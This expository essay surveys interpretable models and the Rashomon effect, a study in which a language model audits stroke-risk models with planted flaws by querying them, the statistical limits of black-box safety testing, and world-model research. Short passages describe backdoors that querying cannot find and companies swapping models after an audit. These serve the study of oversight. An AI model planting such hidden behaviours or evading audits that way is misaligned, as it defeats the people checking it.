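Rudin's argument works well against a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but auditors often want to know something much smaller. If an auditor changes one defendant's age and the score falls from 8 to 5, she has learned exactly how the model responds to that change, without having to reproduce the model. Rudin would rather call such findings "summaries of predictions" than explanations, but they can still expose faults. Rudin accepts this in the case of a neural network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays and had learned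 to use the word "portable", which marked the type of X-ray machine. She thinks even a post hoc explanation would have revealed this.

Finally, she argues that people seldom need a black box, at least for *structured data*, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Showing readable models to the power company's engineers helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because their comments led the team to correct the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked for a black box and an explanation of it. An additive model, the kind that Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia, predicted just as well as a black box and won a prize. Four types of model were also about equally accurate on the stroke data that researchers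 later used to test audits.

Rudin says she has yet to find a high-stakes decision that needs a complete black box. She suggests a law banning black boxes from certain decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

People contesting a decision need different information from people auditing a model for safety. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. That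 could help a customer challenge their own score, but a safety auditor needs to know how the model scores everyone, including people it has not yet rated, and would find the formula very useful.

### Why a readable model often exists

Breiman noticed that very different models often have almost the same error. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The *Rashomon set* contains all the models of a given kind whose error is within some small margin ε of the best:

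error of the model ≤ lowest error + ε.

The drug doses from earlier give a simple example. A rule that puts weight w on the dose swallowed and 1 − w on the dose in the chart has an error of 1 + 0.02 × (1 − w)². If ε is 0.02, every weight from 0 to 1 is in the set. For the COMPAS data, *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions that all use the same six facts about the Broward defendants.

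Breiman used the effect to argue that we learn little about nature from an equation just because it fits the data well. Rudin uses it to argue that accurate models can be readable, because if many different models are nearly as good as the best, at least one of them is probably simple.

Rudin (2025) explains this geometrically in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, treating each model as a point, with similar models close together. A large Rashomon set contains whole neighbourhoods of good models. If every neighbourhood of that size contains a simple model, some of the good models must be simple.

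In this theory the large sets come from noise, meaning that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Noise makes complicated models perform worse on new cases, so analysts switch to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those models perform about equally well. Noise also reduces the accuracy lost by using a simple model. Suppose the more likely outcome happens 60% of the time and a simple model contradicts the best one in 5% of cases. In those cases the simple model is right 40% of the time instead of 60%, so it loses only one percentage point of accuracy overall. If the outcomes were certain, the same disagreements would lower its accuracy by five points.

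The theory therefore depends on the assumptions that outcomes are noisy enough and that simple models can closely imitate complicated ones. Even under these assumptions, a good simple model is only likely to exist, and finding it can be a hard computing problem. Rudin thinks this difficulty is partly why Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Breiman's method for growing decision trees chose one split at a time and could miss the best tree. Newer programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, and can list all the good ones for a data set.

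*VAR* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that some indistinguishably good models are inevitable when data are finite, while *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) focuses on how developers' choices produce these sets of models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) examines additive models and notes that some rely on interactions between inputs while others perform as well without them. Which of these models to show a user is still largely unexplored. The choice matters to the people being scored because two equally accurate models can give the same defendant different ratings.

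*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) extends the idea from models to explanations. It defines a set of explanations that are both close to the true one and useful for prediction. In a test on synthetic data, a predictor built on the language model GPT-4o made smaller errors when given explanations with 5% noise than with 10%. The researchers knew the true explanation because they had built the data, but an auditor of COMPAS doesn't know it and so can't measure how close another explanation is to it.

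The Rashomon effect also limits what anyone can learn from a readable alternative. The three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, but they don't show what COMPAS depends on. They are useful to a court willing to replace COMPAS. If the court keeps COMPAS, an auditor still has to investigate it directly.

### Images, text and proteins

Replacement is only an option where a good readable model exists. No known readable model is as accurate as the best neural networks at recognising objects in photographs, writing text or predicting a protein's shape from its sequence.

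Rudin's theory accounts for some of this. She calls image recognition a non-noisy problem, because whether a given photograph contains a chair doesn't vary by chance, and she doesn't expect such problems to have as many good models as noisy ones. She puts language in the same group, but this seems wrong for models that predict the next word. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so the outcome is noisy in her sense, yet no short list of rules comes close to matching these models. A noisy problem can therefore lack an accurate simple model if simple models can't approximate the complicated ones.

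She has tried to make image models easier to follow. In one design, a network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. These networks have been roughly as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. The comparisons are better than a saliency map because they are part of the model's computation. But an ordinary neural network still supplies the features being compared, so a person can't read the whole rule. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduced what it describes as the first method for approximating a Rashomon set in computer vision. The method searches among these partly readable networks.

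Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that the choice between accuracy and interpretability needn't depend on moral values if the model's purpose and setting are clear enough. In those cases, they say, either some model offers both, or one option is plainly better for gaining knowledge. That may settle which model a hospital should use to read scans, but if that model is opaque, the hospital still has to find out whether it is safe.

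### Readable models can still surprise

Even the three-rule list has an oddity that is easy to miss. It predicts a new arrest for a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences, who falls under the second rule, but no new arrest for a 19-year-old woman with the same record, who falls under none of the rules. Her younger age is no reason to expect a lower risk. The list probably has no extra rule for young women because only 220 of the 7,214 defendants were aged 18 to 20 and most defendants were men, so such a rule would have improved accuracy too little to justify adding it.

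Larger readable models leave more room for this. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, look for surprises automatically by searching for the inputs on which a new model differs most from a reference model that people already trust. In an additive model that predicted whether people had high incomes, the search led them to a strange dip in one of the curves, which anyone could have seen by looking at the right part of the graph. Reporting a capital loss of between $1,598 and $1,759 sharply lowered the prediction, although people who report such losses usually earn a lot.

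In a simplified mortgage example, the reference model was a small decision tree that gave applicants a low chance of approval if their debts took more than 52% of their income. An additive model gave some of these applicants a much higher chance because they had asked for preapproval. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction. In another case the additive model seemed better, so a large difference between the models is only a reason to investigate.

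Readable structure makes this search much easier. In an additive model without interactions, the highest possible score is the sum of the highest points on the curves:

max of [f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …] = max f₁(x₁) + max f₂(x₂) + …

With 46 inputs that can each take ten values, a computer needs to check 460 values instead of 10⁴⁶ combinations. An auditor who can only query a black box can't use this shortcut. If the reference is a constant, checking the 460 values gives the exact worst case across all combinations, including those that no patient or defendant has ever had.

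## An audit of 32 stroke models through queries alone

An auditor who can only query a black box has to work out what the model does from its predictions, because she has no curves to read. In a November 2026 preprint, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang tested how well this can work. They trained models on the records of stroke patients, planted a flaw in most of the models, and asked an AI system to find what was wrong using only the models' predictions.

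### Stroke patients and planted flaws

The patients took part in the International Stroke Trial, which tested whether early treatment with aspirin or heparin helped people who had just had a stroke. *The International Stroke Trial database* (Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska, 2011) describes the trial's records, which cover 19,435 patients from 467 hospitals in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. Liu and Yang used 25 facts that doctors reported as each patient joined, such as age, blood pressure, drowsiness and hemianopia (the loss of half the visual field). They trained their models on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995 and tested them on the 7,686 who joined later.

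Half of the models predicted death within six months, and the other half predicted whether the patient would be dead or dependent on other people's help at six months. For each outcome, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, an additive model with pairs like the one for pneumonia, a set of boosted trees and a neural network. They measured accuracy by the C statistic, another name for the AUC that Caruana and colleagues used. All eight scored between 0.789 and 0.794. The logistic regressions scored 0.794, so the black boxes were no more accurate than the readable models on these data.

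Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model by adding an extra term, δ, to its score, which is the logarithm of the odds:

flawed score = original score + δ.

In eight copies, δ lowered the score by 1.0 for one group of patients, such as women with hemianopia. This reduces a 20% risk to about 8%.

In another eight, it reversed the effect of a known risk factor, much as asthma had lowered the predicted risk for pneumonia patients. The formula was

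δ = −2 × (score with the factor − score without it).

For example, drowsiness raised one model's score by about 1.1 on average and lowered the flawed copy's score by the same amount.

In the last eight, the score jumped up or down by 1.0 at an arbitrary point, for instance when systolic blood pressure passed 159.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI. It could run calculations and ask for a model's score for any patient it made up, but it could not see the models' weights or the trial's records. Its instructions were to describe what the model computes, list the model's problems, and list any relationships in it that doctors would not expect. The instructions described the three kinds of problem but didn't mention that anyone had planted one. Astra audited each of the 32 models in three separate sessions, without knowing which eight were clean. A typical session took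 16 minutes and 12 rounds of calculation. A program judged its reports by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

### How an audit by query works

One of the flawed models, a neural network that predicted death, gave women with hemianopia a score 1.0 too low. The table shows how four otherwise identical patients might score. The numbers are invented, except for the 1.0 error.

| | No hemianopia | Hemianopia |
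|---|---|---|
| Man | −1.5 (18% risk) | −1.0 (27% risk) |
| Woman | −1.4 (20% risk) | −1.9 (13% risk) |

Suppose the auditor starts with the man who has no hemianopia and changes one fact at a time. Hemianopia raises his score by 0.5, and changing his sex raises it by 0.1. Neither effect looks wrong. She finds the flaw only when she changes both facts together. If the two effects simply added up, the woman with hemianopia would score −0.9, a risk of 29%. The model gives her −1.9, so the departure is

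−1.9 − (−1.5 + 0.5 + 0.1) = −1.0.

The 25 inputs form only 300 pairs, and a program can check all of them on many invented patients. Two of the eight planted groups had three conditions instead of two, but the 2,300 combinations of three inputs are still few enough to check.

To search more systematically, the auditor asks for the scores of thousands of varied patients and fits a surrogate to them, a formula that only adds up a separate effect for each input. She then looks for groups of patients whose real scores are consistently higher or lower than the surrogate predicts. In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), Astra chose this method without prompting. When the auditor finds such a group, she can add a term for it to the surrogate and search again.

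The average gap for women with hemianopia will be smaller than 1.0, because the fitted formula partly makes up for the flaw by lowering its general effects for women and for hemianopia. Liu and Yang noticed this before the audits began. They decided to refit the formula with an extra term for the group and use the size of that term instead of the average gap.

An implausible step is easier to find, because the auditor can query the same patient at a range of blood pressures and see where the score jumps. She also needs medical knowledge to recognise a reversed effect, as with the asthma rule.

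### What Astra found

Liu and Yang scored each surrogate by comparing it with the audited model on the test patients:

R² = 1 − (average squared gap between surrogate and model) / (variance of the model's scores).

A perfect copy has an R² of 1. Astra's surrogates averaged 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler surrogate that Liu and Yang fitted. The average gap between surrogate and model was 0.126, which would turn a risk of 20% into about 22%. The neural networks were the hardest to copy, with an average R² of 0.941.

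These surrogates were faithful but not very readable. Half of them had 128 terms or more, while Liu and Yang's had 42. A surrogate can also have a high R² and still miss a fault in the model, because R² is based on an average over all patients. If a model's scores have a variance of 1.5, an R² of 0.976 leaves an average squared gap of 0.036 between the model's scores and the surrogate's. Missing a shift of 1.0 in 1% of patients would account for only about 0.01 of that.

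Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions. The three sessions on each model always agreed, so the result is better counted as 23 of 24 flaws. Liu and Yang's 95% interval for the success rate runs from 80% to 99%. The flaw Astra missed was the smallest of the reversals. In the clean model, a visuospatial disorder, which makes it hard to judge where things are, raised the score by an average of 0.29. For a patient whose predicted risk would be 20% without the disorder, the reversal changed the prediction from 25% to 16%.

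Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to search for the three kinds of flaw by querying the models, and it found all 24. They had built its search around the flaws they planted and given it a list of known risk factors, advantages that Astra lacked. Still, somebody who knows what kind of flaw to look for may not need a language model to find it. The experiment doesn't answer the more interesting question of what Astra would find if nobody had named the kinds of flaw in advance.

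### Too many problems

Astra reported 1,132 problems, and Liu and Yang's program could check 1,089 of them on the models. Of these, 655 (60%) failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. They had expected at most 10% to fail.

The check required an effect of at least 0.25 on average across patients, but many of Astra's reports described smaller effects or effects that occurred only for certain patients. Liu and Yang therefore sorted the failures again to separate small effects from mistakes. This second sorting is less trustworthy than the original check because they chose its thresholds after seeing the results.

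| Kind of problem | Could be checked | Passed | Real but small, or only for some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 459 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 491 | 164 |

So 15% of the checkable reports described something that the program could not find in the model at all. Reports of steps were the most reliable, but they were often trivial, because the predictions of boosted trees and Liu and Yang's additive models move in small steps by design. Astra reported around 20 problems per session for these models, compared with 1.5 for the logistic regressions. More than half of the reports that an effect ran in the wrong direction described something the program could not find. A doctor would probably take these reports most seriously, since the asthma fault was of this kind.

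In 68 of the 69 sessions where Astra found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first. This would be very useful to a user who already knew that the model was flawed. But Astra also listed problems in 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models. The first problem on those lists passed the check in only six sessions, and in 11 the program could not find it in the model. A hospital therefore can't tell from the list alone whether its model is flawed.

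Anyone who can query the stroke model can check these reports without patient data. If Astra reports that the score drops by 0.8 at age 72, a program can query the model for the scores of many made-up patients on either side of that age. Liu and Yang recommend using the language model to propose problems and a program to check each one before a person reads the list. This would remove the mistakes but leave the small steps, and someone would still have to decide which of those matter.

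### Right about the model, often wrong about patients

Astra also listed relationships in the clean models that doctors would not expect, such as two conditions that together raised the risk by more than their separate effects. Liu and Yang merged repeats within each model and removed well-known risk factors, which left 601 relationships. They tested each one on the later patients by adding a term for it to a logistic regression with all 25 inputs. A relationship "held" if the term had the direction Astra had stated and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

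Only 68 of the 601 relationships (11%) held, while random pairs of inputs with randomly chosen directions held 6% of the time. All 17 well-known relationships that Liu and Yang tested for comparison held, so the test could detect strong effects, though it probably missed some weak but real ones.

A conventional search of the training data did at least as well as Astra. Liu and Yang ran a program that looked for the strongest relationships in the patient records, and 28% of its 101 candidates held, though that list was shorter and contained only the best candidates. After they removed every relationship that the training data did not support, the rates were similar, at 33% for Astra and 30% for the search.

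Astra's surrogates matched the models closely, but most of its list would have misled a researcher hoping to learn about strokes. A flexible model also learns accidental patterns in its training data, and a faithful description of the model includes them. A safety auditor might still want the list, because if a pattern is absent from later patients, the model may raise or lower someone's predicted risk for no good reason.

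Even the relationships that held may not apply to patients today. The later patients belonged to the same trial, and Sandercock and colleagues note that none of its patients received clot-dissolving drugs and few hospitals then had specialised stroke units. Liu and Yang's test can show that a relationship lasted from one part of the trial to the next, but not what would happen under modern care or whether changing one of the inputs would help anyone.

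### Seeing the weights added little

Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks. Its surrogates for these networks had an average R² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone.

Liu and Yang tested this more thoroughly in an earlier study. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks of up to 38,401 weights to predict who would die. In some networks they planted a relationship, such as a laboratory value becoming dangerous only above a certain level. They gave Astra either the weights as text with no way to run calculations, a calculator that held the weights, or a calculator that returned only predictions.

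Without a calculator, Astra found the planted relationship in every session on networks with 353 weights. Under the same instructions on networks with 3,457 weights, it found one kind of relationship in all three sessions but the other kind in only one of three. With a calculator, it found the planted relationship in all 39 sessions, including 12 that allowed only queries, and it raised no false alarms in 21 sessions on networks with nothing planted.

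To test a more realistic fault, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network scored these women 1.6 too low. Astra identified the group almost exactly in all six sessions, three with access to the network's weights and three without. An ordinary program that only queried the network found the group in less than a second, but put the age cutoff at 70 instead of 65.

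The weights added little here, probably because these networks had at most 20 inputs and their outputs mostly changed smoothly, so a few thousand well-chosen queries could reveal nearly everything of interest. The result may not carry over to models with far more possible inputs or to faults that appear only under unusual conditions.

### Small targets

The 24 flaws in the stroke models were large. All but one affected at least 6% of patients. The exception, a reversed effect of unconsciousness, affected only 1% of patients but changed their scores by 3.85 on average.

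An independent experiment shows how much harder a narrow flaw can be to find. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan could go to automatic planning or needed a physicist. The right answers followed four written rules. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, audited the networks.

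When Nusrat and Nusrat hid a whole rule from a network or moved one of its thresholds, Claude found the flaw in all 15 networks by reading the weights. It also found all five of the flaws that it looked for by querying, using at most 150 queries for each. Nusrat and Nusrat then trained three networks with a narrow trigger. The networks were supposed to send a request to a physicist if it named a missing body structure, but the training data contained an exception for when the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Claude found the trigger in one of these networks from the weights and in another by querying.

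The volumes ranged from 80 to 400, so the exception covered one volume in 80. If a fifth of the requests also mark a structure as missing, as in Nusrat and Nusrat's random test requests, one request in 400 meets both conditions. An auditor sending 150 random requests has about a 31% chance of including one. If she marks a structure as missing in every request, her chance rises to 85%, which would take several hundred more requests to reach at random.

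Claude also overlooked a flaw that nobody had planted. In a pilot study, Nusrat and Nusrat hid one rule from four networks, and Claude found that flaw in each. But when a request's only problem was a missing structure, the networks still sent it to automatic planning about a quarter of the time, and Claude did not report this. Claude was reading the weights, so the result doesn't directly measure what queries can find, but it is a reason to be cautious about success rates that count only planted flaws.

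### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose that a fault appears on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that N random queries all miss it is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/N.

An auditor who runs N random tests and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general form, in which an auditor needs about ln(1/η)/p queries to keep the chance of missing a fault with failure rate p down to η.

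| How often the fault appears | Chance that 10,000 random queries hit it | Queries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 3 billion |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises a failure when she sees one. A predicted risk of 13% for a woman with hemianopia doesn't look like a mistake until the auditor compares it with the predictions for other patients.

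Rare faults matter most for models that many people use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that safety tests of language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while the models answer billions a day. In a billion queries, a one-in-a-million fault would occur about a thousand times.

The 3/N bound, like an accuracy score, holds only if the test queries resemble the ones people will send. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers tested mostly in good weather and sold to someone who lives where it always snows.

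Jones and colleagues used a small set of test prompts to forecast the highest risk in a much larger set. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that never produces a harmful answer in testing may still have a small chance of producing one. They measured this chance for each test prompt and tracked how the highest value grew as they added prompts. On a suitable scale, it grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they extended the line to make their forecasts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

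The method needs test prompts from the same source as the later ones, and it relies on the ten riskiest test prompts to indicate what the rest will be like. It would probably miss a fault that has a single trigger and no effect on any other prompt, because there would be no trend to extend.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, try to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which are too small for random sampling. They break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before, and a program can estimate each step's probability from a modest sample. But their method samples internal activations instead of prompts, so it is not a black-box audit. They tested it on very small language models,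 and the accuracy of its estimates depends on how well a simplified description of the activations fits the real ones.

### Choosing better queries

An auditor can't try every input to a language model, whether looking for a hidden objective or a simple fault. These models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. At a billion queries a second, trying them all would take 10⁴¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

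An auditor can do better than random querying if the fault follows a pattern she can guess. Astra didn't need to try every possible stroke patient, because each flaw depended on at most three inputs or on a single cut-off, and Astra was looking for flaws of that kind. Srivastava proves that if a trigger follows no pattern, N queries have at most an N × p chance of hitting it, however the auditor chooses them.

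Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, reach a related conclusion about companies that try to cheat. In their setup, a regulator checks whether a company's model approves two groups of people at similar rates. After the audit, the company can replace the model with any other that gives the same answers to the regulator's queries. If the company uses a type of model flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing the queries protects the regulator better than picking them at random, because the model's answers to some queries don't limit its answers to others.

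Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant some behaviours in a model that no feasible amount of querying will find. Liu and Yang did not try to make their flaws hard to find, so Astra's success is evidence that queries can find ordinary mistakes, but little evidence that they can find deliberate sabotage.

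## A network that predicts orbits without learning gravity

The stroke models took 25 facts that doctors already had names for, so an auditor could change one fact and see how the predicted risk changed. Many neural networks take only a long sequence of numbers or words, and anything they learn about the world that produced the sequence stays in their activations. Some researchers hope that such a network, given enough data, will discover how the world works because that is the best way to predict it. A network that predicted well would then also contain an explanation. Planetary orbits are a good test of this hope because people have known the right explanation for more than 300 years.

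### Two ways to continue an orbit

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where planets would be, but not to explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton later explained it by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

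Either idea can be used to predict a planet's next position. Suppose that a planet circles its sun at a distance of 1, in units that make the sun's pull there equal to 1, and that an astronomer records its position every 0.2 units of time. The last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Kepler's method fits a curve to all the past positions, here a circle, and continues along it to (0.980, 0.199). Newton's method uses the last two positions and the pull, which points towards the sun:

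next position = 2 × current − previous + pull × 0.2²

across: 2 − 0.980 − 0.040 = 0.980

up: 0 + 0.199 + 0 = 0.199.

The answers agree to three decimal places, so a test on undisturbed orbits can't show which method produced them. But if the sun's mass doubled at that moment, Newton's method would put the planet at 0.940 across, while the curve through the old positions would still give 0.980.

### An accurate network

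Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* which kind of predictor a neural network becomes. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with 109 million weights to predict the next token.

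The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by looking at how it adapted to new tasks. Someone who sees the numbers 3, 5 and 7 may continue with 9 if they assume the numbers are odd numbers, or with 11 if they assume they are primes. Both continuations fit the examples, so the choice reveals the assumption. A network's tendency to continue in one way rather than another is its *inductive bias*. The test had five steps.

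1. The researchers chose an account of the world to test. In Newtonian mechanics, what happens next depends on a system's *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies.
2. They made 100 small data sets. For each one they picked a simple function of the state, such as a planet's horizontal position plus three times its mass, and recorded its value at 100 points on simulated orbits.
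3. They *fine-tuned* a separate copy of the network on each data set, which means that they trained it a little further, to predict those values.
4. They ran all 100 copies on the same new orbits and checked which pairs of points received similar predictions.
5. They compared this pattern with that of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as its input.

Individual copies of the network often made different predictions for points with very similar Newtonian states, and similar predictions for points with very different states. If the network had relied on the Newtonian state, each copy would have made nearly the same prediction for any two points with nearly the same state.

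### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the network could predict forces. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. This method, *symbolic regression*, tries combinations of operations such as multiplication, sines and exponentials, and favours short formulas that fit well. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws.

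| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five don't contain the distance. When the researchers applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the search could find the right answer.

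Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are poor, the formula mostly describes their errors. The five formulas are therefore better evidence that the fine-tuned network followed no single law than that it followed any of them.

Vafa and colleagues considered whether the task was unfair because the simulated suns were so much heavier than the planets. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The search then returned a force proportional to m₁/e^r, which is also wrong.

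They found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. Nearly all the moves these networks rated most likely were legal. But when the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board from the moves, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. It had apparently kept enough information about the board to predict the next move but lost some other details.

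### Was the network or the test at fault?

Two groups replied in 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way the network received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training as its own random list of 768 numbers, so the network has to learn from examples that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the true coordinates from those lists with a weighted sum, the R² was 0.86. Without an accurate map of space, a network can't work out the distance between two bodies, let alone the force. They grant that the network might have stored a better map in some form that a weighted sum would miss.

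Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training mostly fixed this, but the networks still did not learn Newton's law. They learned it only when the number of past positions they received as input was cut from 100 to two.

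The evidence comes from *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's activations, each fitted to match a known quantity. If the sum matches closely, the activations contain that quantity in a simple form.

| Past positions the network could see | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given a long history of positions had learned something like Kepler's ellipses. It also predicted better over long periods, because an ellipse fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Someone choosing between these networks by accuracy would have picked the one that hadn't learned Newton's law.

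The fix may not work on the original problem. Liu and colleagues gave every orbit the same sun, so a planet's position was enough to determine the pull on it. Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass from half to five times that of our sun, and two positions are not enough to determine how strongly an unfamiliar sun pulls. In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), Liu adds that hard limits on how much earlier input a network can use are undesirable for tasks such as generating video, which has to stay consistent over time.

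In the second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test itself, fine-tuning, damages what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network's weights unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. The probe recovered a force that falls with the square of the distance, with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. They found that fine-tuning had made the network discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This would explain why three of the five strange laws contain a mass but no distance.

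Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulated supernovas, but the networks predicted the explosions badly. Fine-tuned networks still estimated the explosion's internal energy with high accuracy, presumably because they had learned to do so during fine-tuning.

These are good reasons to distrust a test that changes the network. But a probe can succeed by detecting information the network never uses. Speed, distance and force are closely related along an orbit, much like the correlated inputs that made it hard to say which variables mattered in Breiman's hepatitis data. Vafa and colleagues had already raised this objection to probes. The original network may therefore contain usable information about the force and still predict orbits some other way.

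*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to keep the two questions apart. The researchers trained similar transformers to predict a planet's next position, and trained some of them to output its angular momentum as well. These networks forecast orbits better, even though the researchers ignored the extra output when forecasting. But across all the experiments, networks that output a physical quantity more accurately did not always make better long forecasts.

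The clearest improvements came in separate video experiments that used equations of motion to make predictions. One network estimated a pendulum's position and speed from two images, then calculated the next 400 steps with equations that were partly supplied by the researchers and partly learned. Its typical error was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a network that repeatedly predicted features of the next image.

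### A network that adds on a circle

In one well-known case, researchers did find the mechanism behind a network's accuracy. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113.

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right, but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

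The network turns numbers into angles using five main waves, which Nanda and colleagues label by their frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the wave with frequency 14, adding 1 to a number increases its angle by 14/113 of a full circle. The number 100 therefore corresponds to 12.389 turns and the number 20 to 2.478 turns. Together they make 14.867 turns, which ends 0.867 of the way round the circle. The number 7 has the same angle, because 7 × 14/113 = 0.867.

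The network doesn't add the angles directly. It stores the cosine and sine of each one and combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B.

For 100 and 20 on this wave, the rule gives 0.76 − 0.09 = 0.67, which is the cosine of 0.867 of a turn. The network does the same for the sine and for the other four waves.

It then scores every possible answer c from 0 to 112. On each wave, the score is

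cos(2π × frequency × (a + b − c) / 113),

which equals 1 only if c is the correct answer. The table shows the scores of three possible answers to 100 + 20, giving each wave equal weight. In the real network the weights differ somewhat.

| Answer | Wave 14 | Wave 35 | Wave 41 | Wave 42 | Wave 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
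| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

A single wave would hardly be enough to identify the right answer, 7. On wave 14, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, almost as high as 7. The other waves separate the two, because only 7 is at the top of all five.

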